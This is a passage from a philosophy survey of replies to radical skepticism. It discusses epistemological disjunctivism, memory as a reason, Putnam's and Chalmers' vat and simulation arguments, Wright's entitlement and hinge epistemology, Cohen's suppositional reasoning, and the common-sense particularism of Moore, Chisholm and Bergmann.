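An example from Milburn and Moon raises a further difficulty. At nine o'clock Josh sees droppings, tracks and signs of gnawing in his kitchen, and a minute later he infers that he has mice. If he now knows this and all knowledge is evidence, his evidence now includes the fact that he has mice, which guarantees that his belief is true. Yet he has learned nothing new about his kitchen since nine. Milburn and Moon find it absurd that he should have more support for his belief later. A follower of Williamson can reply that Josh's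 belief still rests on the droppings and tracks, and that the new evidence helps to support only further conclusions. That is sensible, but it means that when a fact is part of someone's evidence, this does not explain why she was justified in believing it in the first place.

### Telling the two cases apart

If Ruth can know by reflection that she sees a table, she can deduce that she is not hallucinating. Yet disjunctivists agree that she could not distinguish seeing a table from a perfect hallucination of one. Pritchard answers that knowing which case one is in does not always require being able to discriminate between them. In his example, taken from Dretske, a zoo visitor looking at a zebra can use her background knowledge about zoos to rule out that it is a painted mule, even though she could not detect the disguise by looking.

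Williamson's view allows a similar answer. A very drunk man may be unable to tell that he is not sober, but this does not show that a sober man cannot know he is sober. The same could be true of Ruth and her twin.

Pritchard's example helps less against the vat hypothesis, because he thinks that hypothesis puts all such background knowledge in question. He also calls it immodest to claim a factive reason for dismissing radical skeptical hypotheses, so he combines disjunctivism with a Wittgensteinian view about the limits of rational evaluation.

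Echeverri (2022), in *Epistemological Disjunctivism and the Conditionality Problem for Externalism*, argues this with the example of a shopper named Hannah. She sees asparagus at a market stall and phones her husband to suggest it for lunch. She then remembers the hypothesis that somebody recently put her brain in a vat. Replying that she sees the asparagus would not help, since that would be like checking an eyewitness's honesty by asking the eyewitness. Hannah has an accessible factive reason only if she is in the good case, and she cannot tell by reflection whether she is. So disjunctivists, like reliabilists, have to say that she knows *if* conditions are favorable. Echeverri thinks that disjunctivism still answers the underdetermination paradox, but not much better than some forms of externalism do. This seems fair, because denying a premise of the paradox does not require Hannah to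 prove anything to a doubter.

### Losing a reason by thinking about it

In Echeverri (2022), in *A-Rational Epistemological Disjunctivism*, the charge is more serious. Disjunctivism may itself lead to skepticism once a person has understood a skeptical hypothesis. Adapted to Ruth, and somewhat simplified, the argument is:

1. Ruth believes that there is a table because she sees that there is. She also understands that if she were a brain in a vat, her apparent reason would mislead her and she could not detect this.
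2. Once a person recognizes that a hypothesis has this implication for one of her reasons, that reason is no longer reflectively accessible to her.
3. Ruth can regain access to it only if she has independent reasons that favor her seeing the table over her being in a vat.
4. She has no such reasons.
5. So she no longer has a reason that is both factive and accessible.
6. According to disjunctivism, she therefore no longer has perceptual knowledge that there is a table.

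Echeverri supports step 2 with two cases in which Hannah is looking at a zebra. If Paul tells her the animal is a crocodile, she can reasonably answer that she can see it is a zebra. If Jack tells her it is a mule, painted so well that no ordinary visitor could tell the difference, the same answer would be irrational.

Step 4 relies on principles that disjunctivists use against their rivals. Disjunctivists hold that how things seem cannot favor the table hypothesis over the vat hypothesis, because things would seem the same in a vat. Ruth's background knowledge about surgery is either something her twin could share or something she can no longer access, for the same reason as before. Disjunctivists also doubt that anyone can learn specific facts about their surroundings without perception.

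The conclusion is hard to believe because it implies that a student could lose all her perceptual knowledge by understanding the first lecture of a philosophy course. Echeverri avoids it by holding that perceptual knowledge rests on basic abilities to perceive and recognize things, not on reasons we can access by reflection. This lets Ruth keep her knowledge but gives up the claim that made Pritchard's view distinctive.

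A disjunctivist could instead restrict step 2 to hypotheses that someone has given us a reason to believe. Echeverri (2016), in *How to undercut radical skepticism*, describes Pritchard's distinction between rationally motivating a hypothesis and merely raising it. Jack rationally motivates his hypothesis if he says that he inspected the animal and found paint. If he only mentions that it could be a painted mule, he merely raises the hypothesis, and Hannah may ignore it. Pritchard thinks that radical skeptical hypotheses can only be merely raised, since evidence for them would undermine itself. Echeverri objects that a philosopher might motivate them by reasoning that does not depend on experience.

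Such reasoning could at most show that Ruth *could* be in a vat, which is not a reason to think that she is. So the restriction looks defensible. But Pritchard would have to withdraw or qualify his remark that recognizing a global skeptical hypothesis is enough to "neutralize" a person's empirical reasons before he could use the restriction.

### The science of perception

Tyler Burge has a different complaint, that disjunctivism conflicts with perceptual psychology. Goldhaber (2019), in *Does perceptual psychology rule out disjunctivism in the theory of perception?*, presents the objection as three claims that cannot all be true:

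1. The same stimulation of the sense organs can lead to a successful perception or a mistaken one, depending on the circumstances.
2. The same stimulation produces the same kind of perceptual state, provided that the perceiver's psychology is the same and nothing malfunctions.
3. Successful and mistaken perceptions never share a kind of perceptual state.

Suppose a traveler in a desert sees an oasis, and in another case a mirage sends exactly the same pattern of light to her eyes. By claim 2, she is in the same kind of perceptual state in both cases, so claim 3 is false. Psychologists have good evidence for claim 1. For example, an observer who stands still and has no landmarks cannot distinguish a chair at fifteen meters from a larger one at twenty. Burge regards claim 2 as basic to nearly all scientific study of perception, because psychologists explain perceptions by describing how the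 visual system transforms what reaches the eyes.

Goldhaber answers that epistemological disjunctivists need not accept claim 3, because they say only that the two states differ in the support they give to beliefs. They can grant that both states make it appear to the traveler that there is an oasis, which helps explain why she cannot tell them apart. Goldhaber adds that psychologists identify perceptual states mainly by what people report and how they behave, not by whether the states provide knowledge. Similarly, someone can explain the electronics of a calculator without explaining why its answers are correct.

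This reply removes the inconsistency. Burge's objection is more troubling for disjunctivism about the nature of experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception*, defenders of that view all deny that perceptions and hallucinations belong to a common kind. But the reply makes epistemological disjunctivism look less dramatic. If Ruth and her twin share a state in which there appears to be a table, an opponent can describe Ruth's advantage as that shared state plus favorable surroundings. Part of the dispute is then whether the surroundings are part of her reason or only determine whether relying on it leads to knowledge.

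### Whether the argument requires so strong a reply

Smith thinks that adopting disjunctivism to escape the comparative argument would be "a considerable overreaction", as the example of the hidden die shows. Nobody can see how the die landed, so nobody has a factive reason to think that it did not land on six. A disjunctivist will presumably still say that the evidence favors a lower number. That requires accepting that evidence can favor a proposition without guaranteeing it, and Smith thinks that anyone who accepts this can reject the skeptic's claim about the vat without disjunctivism. He concludes only that disjunctivism needs support from elsewhere, not that it is false.

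Smith is right if the skeptic's best support for her premise is that a brain in a vat could have Ruth's experiences. Disjunctivism is more useful against the inferential argument, which says that Ruth needs good reasoning from her experience to the conclusion that there is a table. The die is not a counterexample to this requirement, because anyone who understands dice can reason that a lower number is more likely. But if Ruth's evidence is that she sees that there is a table, it entails her belief, and the requirement does not apply.

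### Remembering as a reason

Ruth cannot remember that she ate porridge unless she ate it, just as she cannot see that something is so unless it is so. People commonly defend beliefs about the past by saying that they remember. In Milburn and Moon's example, someone at lunch tells a doubtful colleague, "I distinctly remember that I left the door unlocked." If Ruth's reason is that she remembers eating porridge, that reason favors her belief over Russell's hypothesis, on which she would only seem to remember.

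Stored beliefs are harder to account for. Michael, for example, knows that snow is white even during a dreamless nap. Milburn and Moon consider whether his reason could be that he remembers that snow is white. They reject this because they think remembering something includes believing it, so his belief would support itself.

Kwok and colleagues reply that Michael can become aware that he remembers this, even without an image of snow, and that sleepers are a problem for any view that requires accessible reasons. They also deny that remembering always includes believing, since someone might remember an event and distrust the memory. A harder case is a quiz contestant who correctly answers that Elizabeth I died in 1603 but thinks he may be guessing. If he knows the date, he knows it without access to the fact that he remembers it. Kwok and colleagues say that this is not a paradigm case, so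 their theory does not have to cover it. That is consistent, but people recall much of what they have learned in this way.

Philosophers also disagree about whether remembering is a kind of knowing. *Remembering Entails Knowing* defends the view that it is, which fits Williamson's claim that knowledge is the most general attitude a person can have only toward truths. Lai (2022), in *Remembering is not a kind of knowing*, argues that someone can remember a fact without knowing it. Saying that Ruth knows about the porridge because she remembers it is less informative if remembering is a kind of knowing.

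Lai (2024), in *Memory Scepticism*, objects that disjunctivists have not shown that memory experiences are factive even in paradigm cases. The grammar of "remember" does not show this, since people say that an old fisherman remembers the fish being enormous even when they know it was small. Milburn and Moon explain this usage by distinguishing remembering from seeming to remember, but then we need to know whether Ruth remembers or only seems to.

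The research on constructed memories makes that question more pressing. Suppose Ruth did have honey on her porridge, but her memory filled in that detail. Her apparent memory is accurate, but it would have included the honey even if the jar had been empty. A disjunctivist can say that she does not remember the honey. But the more often memory works like this, the fewer of our accurate apparent memories give us factive reasons. If the disjunctivist instead counts the honey as remembered because the apparent memory is accurate, having a factive reason seems to be little more than being right by luck.

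Burge's objection to disjunctivism about perception has a counterpart for memory. In *Memory and Disjunctivism*, Schwartz points out that if a state must be accurate to count as memory, some form of disjunctivism about seeming to remember follows. He then uses a causal argument of the kind associated with Burge to reject a strong form of disjunctivism about what such states fundamentally are. A disjunctivism only about reasons can survive that argument, for the same reason Goldhaber gives in the case of perception.

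In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) suggests how Ruth could have better evidence without a better present experience. He argues that a person's evidence does not depend only on how she is now, because she can retain facts about the past and reason from them directly. His example varies one by Frank Arntzenius, in which a coin toss sends a traveler to Shangri-La either over the mountains or by sea. Guardians there replace the memories of anyone who came by sea with false memories of the mountains. A traveler who crosses the mountains knows on the way that she is doing so. Many people think she should become unsure when she arrives, since she would have the same apparent memories if she had come by sea. This verdict suggests that only her present state counts as evidence, and Weatherson's variation is meant to show that other things count too.

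But the original example is hard for disjunctivists because the traveler knows that memory tampering was as likely as not. Disjunctivists can treat that knowledge as a defeater. Ruth has no similar reason to suspect her memory of breakfast. But if merely understanding Russell's hypothesis made her factive memories inaccessible, as step 2 of Echeverri's argument suggests, she would lose her knowledge of the past as well. By the time she reached the conclusion, she would also lose access to her reasons for the earlier steps, since she would have to remember accepting them.

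### What a brain in a vat could mean by "vat"

Putnam's argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) begins with a claim about reference. He imagines an ant crawling across sand and happening to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill. Putnam argues that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him. He thinks that words and mental images, too, are not about something merely because they resemble it, and that they also need a suitable connection to what they represent.

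He then imagines a universe in which all conscious creatures have always been brains in vats, tended by machinery that exists by chance. No scientist who had seen real vats could have passed the word on to them. One common reconstruction of the argument, applied to Ruth, is:

1. The word "vat" refers to vats only if the speaker's use of it has a suitable causal connection to vats.
2. If Ruth had always been a brain in Putnam's universe, her use of "vat" would have no such connection.
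3. So her word "vat" would not refer to vats. It would refer to whatever in the machinery produces experiences as of vats, or to nothing.
4. But Ruth's word "vat" does refer to vats.
5. So she has not always been a brain in Putnam's universe.

Step 4 looks trivial because anyone who understands a word can say what it refers to by using it again. A brain in Putnam's universe could do this too, and its sentence "my word 'vat' refers to vats" would be true in its own language. Its sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" would also be true, because in its language that sentence is not about vats. Critics therefore doubt that the argument can reassure Ruth unless she already knows which language she speaks. Thomas Nagel thought Putnam had made the skeptical problem worse, because if Ruth were such a brain, there would be a truth about her situation that she could not express.

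Putnam's defenders can answer that Nagel is describing a limit on what the brain can think, not an error in what it believes. This answer is good if the brain's everyday beliefs are true of the machinery, but Putnam's argument does not require them to be true. It would work equally well if the brain's word "vat" referred to nothing.

The argument also doesn't apply if someone put Ruth's brain in a vat an hour ago, because her words would still refer to ordinary things. After decades in the vat, they might come to refer to parts of the program, but the skeptic can rely on a case in which she has been there for only an hour.

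### A kitchen made of bits

David Chalmers argues that if Ruth had always lived in a simulation, most of her ordinary beliefs would be true. On his view, there would be a table in front of her, ultimately made of processes in a computer. She would be wrong about what the table is ultimately made of, but still right that it exists. Similarly, when physicists discovered that solid objects are mostly empty space, people did not conclude that there are no tables.

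In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers breaks the hypothesis into three claims: that something outside physical space and time created the physical world, that computation underlies physical processes, and that our minds lie outside the physical world but interact with it. Each claim is surprising, but none implies that Ruth has no table or that she skipped breakfast.

In later work he supports this with a form of structuralism, according to which physical things are whatever plays the right part in a pattern of causes and effects. In a simulation that is detailed enough, something plays the part of the table by holding up the bowl, blocking the light and staying where Ruth left it.

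One objection is that a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Chalmers can reply that people who have always lived inside the simulation use "wet" for what the storm does to them, even though it does not wet the programmers. Other objections are harder to answer. If Ruth's husband is only part of the program, with no experiences of his own, one of her most important beliefs is false. And someone who thinks we directly grasp what it is for a thing to fill space will deny that a pattern of stored numbers could be a table.

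This last disagreement also affects the explanatory argument. Vogel and Hasan compare real space with a computer that must imitate it, and conclude that real space is the better explanation. If Chalmers is right, a program that gets every distance and shape right might be one way for space to exist, and then it would not be a skeptical rival. The skeptic could instead propose a cruder program that computes only what Ruth is looking at. It would make more of her beliefs false, including those about what is behind the stove. But it would need special rules to keep its scenes consistent, which would count against it as an explanation.

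Echeverri reaches a related conclusion in *How to undercut radical skepticism*. He argues that attempts to conceive of someone completely cut off from the world end in an incomplete story, a contradiction or a hypothesis that is not skeptical. Chalmers' account of a lifelong simulation is a good example of the last.

However, the hypothesis that someone was recently moved from a real kitchen into a simulation is still skeptical, for the same reason as the hypothesis of recent envatment. If Ruth and her simulated world had come into being five minutes ago, she would still be wrong about the porridge, though she might be right about the table.

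### Replies to an argument that names no hypothesis

Disjunctivism also applies to the argument from the gap, which mentions no vat or simulation, because disjunctivism concerns Ruth's evidence and not any particular story about how she might be deceived. If disjunctivists are right, she can also reason well from what she sees to further conclusions, such as that her son has been in the kitchen. Anything she knows without an accessible factive reason, perhaps including where Lima is, would need a separate defense.

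Putnam and Chalmers offer less help here. Even if every word Ruth uses refers to something real, she can mistake a hologram for a table, and a person in Chalmers' simulation can hallucinate one. So her experience still does not entail that a table is there. A theory of meaning would give her the linking claim she lacks if it showed that most perceptual beliefs must be true. But Putnam's argument rules out only one way of being wrong, and Chalmers' covers only deceptions that are long and detailed enough. To conclude that her beliefs are mostly true, Ruth would also need a reason to think that shorter or cruder deceptions are improbable, and whether she has one depends on the dispute over prior probabilities.

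Smith allows that on some theories of meaning, a description of a person's experiences might entail a few very general facts about the external world. For example, perhaps Ruth could not think about tables unless her community had at some time dealt with tables. Smith thinks this does not meaningfully help against skepticism, and he seems right. The rival hypothesis "I am having exactly these experiences, and there is no table" means only that there is no table in front of Ruth now, so it is compatible with her having spent her whole life among tables.

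## Whether we may reject skeptical hypotheses without evidence

Crispin Wright thinks that skeptics tacitly assume that nobody has a right to accept a proposition without evidence for it. He grants that we have no evidence against radical skeptical hypotheses but denies that this makes our ordinary beliefs unjustified. White's objection to dogmatism gives this view some appeal, since it suggests that Ruth must be confident that there is no trick lighting before she can learn the table's color by looking.

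### From no evidence to no warrant

Wright presented the view in his half of a symposium, Wright and Davies (2004), *On Epistemic Entitlement*. He uses "warrant" for whatever makes it rational to accept a proposition. A proposition is a *cornerstone* for some class of beliefs if a person without warrant for it could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in the class. For Ruth's beliefs about the past, one cornerstone is that the world did not begin five minutes ago, complete with false memories. The skeptic can argue:

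1. Ruth's apparent memories support beliefs about the past only if she already has warrant for this cornerstone.
2. She could get evidence for the cornerstone only from beliefs about the past, such as that she ate porridge three hours ago.
3. So she cannot get evidence for the cornerstone.
4. So she has no warrant for the cornerstone.
5. So she has no warrant for any belief about the past.

A parallel argument about the table uses the cornerstone that there is a material world, roughly as experience represents it.

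Wright accepts the argument up to step 3 but denies that step 4 follows. Besides evidential justification, there may be a kind of warrant that requires no evidence, which he calls entitlement. If Ruth is entitled to accept the cornerstone, nobody can reasonably criticize her for accepting it, even though no one has evidence that it is true.

It sounds odd to say that someone may rationally *believe* something without any evidence. Wright concedes this for the sake of argument and describes entitlement as a right to *accept* a proposition. Acceptance includes belief, but also taking something for granted, as a court does with a defendant's innocence until the prosecution proves guilt.

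Acting as if a proposition were true is not enough, though. Wright imagines Robinson Crusoe starving on an island where the only food is an unfamiliar fruit. Crusoe should eat it, because he will certainly die otherwise, but he can do so while expecting it to poison him. If Ruth had no opinion about whether her eyes were working, she could act as if there were a table, but she could not rationally believe there was one on the basis of seeing it. Wright concludes that the relevant kind of acceptance is trust, which excludes doubt but does not need evidence.

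### What we are entitled to trust

Wright's main defense against dream and vat hypotheses concerns the presuppositions of an inquiry, meaning anything a person cannot doubt without also doubting the inquiry. He proposes that we are entitled to trust a presupposition if it meets two conditions:

- We have no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
- Any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

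Suppose Ruth has her eyes tested. To read the optician's report, she has to trust her eyes again. However many checks she makes, the last one will depend on something she has not checked. Wright infers that responsible inquiry cannot require people to check everything, so Ruth may trust that she is not dreaming unless she has a specific reason for doubt.

This does not entitle her to accept that there is a material world. Wright admits that this proposition fails the second condition, because we have no idea how to begin justifying it. He can only sketch how an argument about matter might go. He is more hopeful about the past, because people cannot make rational decisions without trusting that nature has regularities they can discover, and their evidence for those regularities comes from the past. Memory is therefore easier to defend than perception on his account, though it usually looks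 harder.

If Ruth has these entitlements, Wright can answer both underdetermination arguments. He can reply to the inferential argument that she may take the missing linking claim on trust, and to the comparative argument that her evidence favors there being a table once she is entitled to set the vat hypothesis aside. Wright denies that every premise of good reasoning needs evidence, though the skeptic may insist that it does.

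### Useful trust and true belief

One worry is that entitlement resembles a patient's reason for believing that she will recover, since the belief is good for her but her reason for holding it is no evidence that she will. Jenkins (2007), in *Entitlement and rationality*, examines several defenses of the claim that entitlement can make acceptance epistemically rational and concludes that none succeeds. Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, considers the reply that trust is a dominant strategy, meaning that it sometimes does better than the alternatives and never does worse. For perception, the argument would be that observation is our best way to learn about objects if our senses are accurate, and that no other method will do better if they are not.

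But Ruth could also suspend judgment. Crusoe loses nothing by eating poisonous fruit, since he would have starved otherwise. However, if Ruth is in a vat and trusts her senses, she acquires thousands of false beliefs that she could have avoided. So trusting her senses is the dominant choice only if false beliefs are no worse than no beliefs, and a skeptic who recommends suspending judgment will not grant that.

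Wright can reply that he is defending people's right to *claim* knowledge and justification. In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Wright (2014) gives the example of someone who says that a blue jay has landed on the bird feeder. If a friend asks whether she takes her eyes to be working, she cannot say she has no view and still stand by her claim. She has to say "Of course", and entitlement would give her the right to say it. This is a good account of what we owe a questioner, but Wright himself calls his approach "damage limitation". The radical skeptic denies that our beliefs are justified, and being entitled to claim that a belief is justified does not make it justified.

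### Rising damp

Wright also considers whether the weakness of a cornerstone might spread to the beliefs that depend on it, like rising damp in a house. If Ruth only trusts that there is a material world, perhaps she only trusts that there is a table. He presents a version of this "leaching" problem that Sebastiano Moruzzi put to him, with three claims that seem not to fit together:

1. If Ruth runs a risk in accepting that there is a material world, she runs a risk in accepting that there is a table.
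2. She does run a risk in accepting that there is a material world, because she has no evidence for it.
3. She knows that there is a table.

Wright rejects the first claim. If there is in fact a material world and Ruth's eyes are working, she may have reliable evidence of a table. The risk affects only her further belief that her evidence is reliable. She may then know that there is a table without knowing that she knows it. This answer is conditional, much as the reliabilist's is.

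Moretti, in *Entitlement, Epistemic Risk, and Scepticism*, restates the problem in terms of justification, so that it also concerns the radical skeptic's conclusion. Moretti and Wright (2022), in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching*, then use White's theorem to make it precise. If p is now the proposition that there is a table, and E the proposition that Ruth has an experience as of one, White's result implies that:

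Pr(not-p given E) > Pr(SH)

So Ruth risks error more by believing that there is a table than by dismissing SH. Suppose, for example, that SH has a probability of 0.2 on her evidence, and that a belief is unjustified if its risk of error is above 0.1. Then dismissing SH is too risky to be justified, and believing that there is a table is even riskier.

Moretti and Wright reject the reply that SH is very improbable on the evidence, because entitlement theorists have conceded that there is no evidence against it. They suggest instead that Ruth is entitled to treat not-SH as *certain*. SH then has probability 0, so White's proof does not apply, since it requires a positive probability. If a critic objects that the probabilities were supposed to measure only her evidence, Moretti and Wright answer that the risk she runs should depend on all her warrant, including entitlements. According to the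 encyclopedia article *Crispin Wright*, they also propose in their joint work that we are entitled to *ignore* the possibility of a skeptical scenario.

Certainty that SH is false causes a new difficulty, because in standard probability theory a hypothesis with a probability of 0 keeps it whatever evidence comes in. But if the words "You are a brain in a vat" ran across Ruth's visual field, she should begin to wonder whether she is one. Wright could say that such an experience would end her entitlement, and with it her certainty. But then the usual rule for updating probabilities would not describe how she should respond to evidence about SH, and he would need to supply another.

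*Entitlement, Leaching and Counter-Closure* argues that leaching does not essentially depend on closure, so denying closure may not prevent it. The table's existence entails that there is a material world, but cornerstones also help people get from evidence to ordinary beliefs, so a weakness in them can matter whatever those beliefs entail. *On Epistemic Alchemy* raises a problem in the opposite direction. If Ruth's experience and her entitlement together justify her belief in the table, she can deduce from it that there is a material world, which seems to turn a mere entitlement into a justified belief. To prevent this, Wright has to deny that her justification transmits to the conclusion.

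### Rival presuppositions

If people may trust what their inquiries presuppose, they might seem entitled to trust nearly anything. Someone who predicts horse races by rolling dice, for example, presupposes that the dice predict the winners. Wright answers that we could easily collect evidence against this method, and that the presuppositions we would need are more secure than the gambler's. The gambler therefore fails the second condition.

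The answer does not work for a method whose results nobody can check independently, such as the special faculty Wright imagines for learning about a realm cut off from ours in space and time. He says that we may be entitled to trust our basic judgments about what is possible, but not any particular theory of what makes them true. That seems reasonable, but it also means that we may trust our senses without being entitled to our particular conception of the material world. He admits that he has not excluded an entitlement to "wood spirits, ectoplasm, gods". Neither we nor a believer in wood spirits could use our entitlements to show that the other is wrong.

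### Hinges

Wright took his inspiration from *On Certainty*, a collection of Ludwig Wittgenstein's last notes. Wittgenstein wrote that we can question and doubt only if some propositions are exempt from doubt, as a door can turn only if its hinges are fixed: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He said he would not look to make sure he had two hands if a blind man asked him. Someone unsure whether she has hands has no better reason to trust her eyes, so Wittgenstein thought that seeing his hands was not evidence that he had them.

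On Pritchard's reading, we can have no reasons for or against these "hinge commitments", because we already rely on them whenever we give reasons. They differ between people and change over time. In 1950, for example, nobody had been to the moon, so a person's certainty of never having been there could be a hinge commitment, but space travel might one day change that. But Pritchard thinks all hinge commitments express a single "über hinge", the conviction that one is not radically and fundamentally mistaken.

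Pritchard denies that hinge commitments are beliefs, at least of the kind that can amount to knowledge. Nobody can have a belief of that kind while recognizing that she has no reason to think it true. The closure principle he defends concerns beliefs that people form by deduction, so it does not apply to hinges. Ruth can therefore know that there is porridge in her bowl without being able to know that she is not in a vat. Surprisingly, she also does not ordinarily *know* that she has hands, since that is a hinge too.

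Pritchard objects that someone can accept a proposition, in Wright's sense, without having a view about whether it is true. This fairly describes Crusoe, but Wright introduced trust to exclude such cases. A clearer difference is that Wright claims a warrant for cornerstones and Pritchard does not. Annalisa Coliva, in *Extended Rationality* (2015), also denies that we have such a warrant. On her view, experience justifies Ruth's belief if she has no defeaters and *assumes* that there is a material world. Nothing justifies this assumption, but it is rational because without it there would be no practice of justifying beliefs by experience.

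Nicola Salvatore, in the symposium on Pritchard's book, worries that hinges lead to relativism. Wittgenstein imagined meeting people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. If each side relies on commitments that are beyond rational evaluation, neither has a rational way to change the other's mind. Pritchard stresses that all people share much of their outlook, including the über hinge, the conviction that they are not radically mistaken. But people who trust oracles can hold this conviction just as firmly, so it does not settle the dispute.

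### Whether hinges answer the underdetermination argument

Pritchard claims that hinges answer the closure argument but not the underdetermination argument. In his view, they explain why Ruth need not be able to know that she is not in a vat. But he points out that even if all rational evaluation takes place against a background of hinges, her reasons might fail to favor an everyday belief over the vat hypothesis.

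His own position makes it hard to separate the two arguments so sharply. He answers the closure argument by saying that Ruth has rationally grounded knowledge of everyday facts, so she must have good reasons for believing them. He also holds that no one can have reasons for doubting a hinge, so she can have none for thinking that she is in a vat. If she has good reasons for p and can have none for SH, then her reasons favor p over SH.

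Pritchard can reply that the skeptic questions whether Ruth's experience is a good reason for p, and that hinges do not show that it is. He is right, and he adds disjunctivism for this reason. But his answer to the closure argument assumes that her reasons are good, so the same doubt affects it. Wright and Coliva think that accepting that there is a material world helps make experience into evidence, so on their views a hinge can help answer the underdetermination argument. If hinges only mark where we can give no further reasons, Pritchard is right that something else must answer it.

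### Reasoning under a supposition

Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, agrees with Wright that Ruth has justification for thinking that looks are not misleading before she looks at anything. But Cohen thinks it is justification for *believing* this, and that she could get it by reasoning. He begins with an inference rule that dogmatists should accept, on which a thing's looking red is a defeasible reason to believe that it is red. Before Ruth opens her eyes in the furniture showroom, she can reason as follows:

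1. Suppose that the table looks red.
2. Then, by the rule, it is red.
3. So, if the table looks red, it is red.

The conclusion no longer depends on the supposition, just as in ordinary conditional reasoning. For example, a man planning a June trip to Tucson does not know what the weather has been like there. He can still suppose that it was hot on every June day his friend Mary spent there, infer that it will be hot during his trip, and conclude that if it was always hot for Mary, it will be hot for him.

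Ruth does not have to go through the steps. Cohen thinks that anyone competent with the rule has propositional justification for the conditional, because she could reach it so easily. This also justifies her in denying that the table is white but looks red under a red lamp. When she later sees a red-looking table and deduces that no lamp is deceiving her, the deduction gives her no new justification. Cohen gives the same explanation for why it is useless to test one's color vision by looking at cards. A similar rule about apparent memories would justify her in believing, before she thinks about breakfast, that if she seems to remember eating porridge, she ate it.

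The conclusion is surprising because whether a table that looks red is red depends on the lighting, the viewer's eyes and perhaps a deceiving demon. It seems that nobody should be able to settle such matters by reflection alone. Cohen admits that the reasoning has an air of "pulling the rabbit out of the hat". He replies that every defeasible rule has this result, including the rules of induction, so anyone who is not a skeptic must accept some justification of this kind.

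Probability theory gives him some support. If we read the conditional as false only when the table looks red but is not, then in the showroom example it had a probability of 0.99 before Ruth looked, just above the 0.98 she ends up giving to the table's being red. In general, if she updates by the standard rule, learning that the table looks red can never make her more confident that it is red than she already was in the conditional. So someone who expects to trust her eyes is already confident that they will not mislead her.

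This does not show that the confidence comes from suppositional reasoning. One could object that the rule justifies only a person who actually has the experience, not one who merely supposes it. In *Suppositional reasoning and perceptual justification* (2016), a reply to objections from James Van Cleve, Cohen maintains that anyone who endorses such rules is committed to prior justification for believing that perception is reliable. The Tucson example supports his view, since the man can use the rule of induction without having Mary's evidence. A critic who rejects the reasoning about the table has to explain why rules about experience are different.

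The radical skeptic will object to the rule itself. Cohen says that its correctness is a necessary truth about rationality and doubts that anything more basic supports it. If he is right, the inferential underdetermination principle is much easier to satisfy than it looked, because Ruth has the linking claim that the skeptic said she lacked and can infer from the table's looking red that it is red. To keep using the principle against her, the skeptic must deny that experience supports such beliefs to begin with, and can't argue for this only from Ruth's inability to supply an inference.

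## Whether common-sense judgments outweigh the skeptic's principles

Most people find it obvious that Ruth is justified in believing there is a table in front of her. This judgment conflicts with the skeptic's requirement that experience have independent support. Philosophers in the common-sense tradition keep the judgment and reject the requirement. They argue that because the skeptic's conclusion is false, one of the premises must be false too, and they think they can reject that premise before anyone has explained what is wrong with it.

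### Reid, Moore and Chisholm

Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish critic of Hume, asked why a skeptic who distrusts perception should trust her own reasoning. He wrote in 1764 that the two faculties "came both out of the same shop", so a maker who supplied one faulty product might have supplied two. A skeptic who rejects perception because of an abstract argument therefore needs to explain why reasoning deserves more trust, although Reid's point does not show that perception is trustworthy.

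Moore made a similar comparison with a pencil. Hume's principles implied that Moore could not know that the pencil in front of him existed. Moore answered that he did know it, so at least one of the principles was false. He later identified four assumptions behind one of Russell's skeptical arguments, and said he was more certain that he knew about the pencil than that any one of the four was true, let alone all of them. He used this argument against the skeptic's principles, whereas he meant his proof from his hands to establish that external objects exist.

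Some invented numbers illustrate how this reasoning applies to the five-premise argument from the gap. The argument is valid, so its conclusion is at least as probable as all five premises together. Someone who is 99 percent confident that Ruth's belief is justified can therefore be at most 1 percent confident that all the premises are true. If she is also 95 percent confident that premises 2 to 5 are all true, she can give premise 1, the inferential underdetermination principle, a probability of at most 6 percent. But the skeptic can use the same arithmetic. Someone who starts out 90 percent confident in all five premises together must be at least 90 percent confident that Ruth's belief is unjustified. To be consistent, people must give something up, but what they should give up depends on how much support each claim has to begin with.

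In the twentieth century, Roderick Chisholm named the two starting points in his work on the ancient "problem of the criterion". To sort good apples from bad, we need a method, but to check the method, we seem to need some apples that we already know are good. Similarly, we can ask which things we know and how to tell whether we know something. A methodist answers the question about criteria first and uses the answer to decide cases. A particularist starts with cases, such as Moore's pencil, and looks for criteria that fit them. According to the skeptic, we cannot answer either question until we have answered the other. Chisholm was a particularist, though he admitted that he could not defend this choice without begging the question.

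The skeptic who uses the inferential underdetermination principle supports it with judgments about cases, such as the witness who cannot tell Bill from his twin, so she is not a pure methodist. If those judgments count in favor of the principle, it is hard to see why the judgment about Ruth should not count against it.

### Weighing one intuition against another

Bergmann's reply to the skeptic is a form of particularism that treats epistemic intuitions as evidence. These intuitions are intellectual seemings about whether a belief is justified or what justification requires. It strongly seems to him that ordinary perceptual and memory beliefs are justified. The inferential underdetermination principle may also seem true, but much less strongly. Since he accepts the skeptic's other premises, he concludes that the principle is false. The same reasoning applies to Ruth's belief about the porridge.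 Dogmatists and reliabilists can both use it because it does not depend on any theory of *why* her beliefs are justified.

In the 2025 symposium, Bergmann stresses that his particularism is moderate. Judgments about cases usually outweigh principles because they are usually stronger, but sometimes a principle is stronger and we should give up the judgment. For example, a gambler who has seen black come up eight times may find it obvious that he is justified in expecting red. After he learns why the spins are independent, the general principle should outweigh his judgment. Bergmann also denies that we must know the full extent of our knowledge before we can learn anything about its criteria.

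This moderation makes the view more plausible but less decisive. On Bergmann's view, the skeptic is wrong only if the judgment about Ruth has more support than the skeptic's principle, and he measures support mainly by how strong the intuitions are. If judgments about cases always outweighed principles, no such comparison would be needed.

### Zeno's runner

Bergmann thinks we can tell that people have justified beliefs, so we may reject the skeptic's argument even without a general theory of justification. He thinks we are in much the same position as people who faced Zeno of Elea's argument in the fifth century BCE that a runner can never finish a race, because she must cover half the course, then half of what remains, and so on without end. People could see runners finish, even though for about two thousand years nobody could say precisely what was wrong with Zeno's argument.

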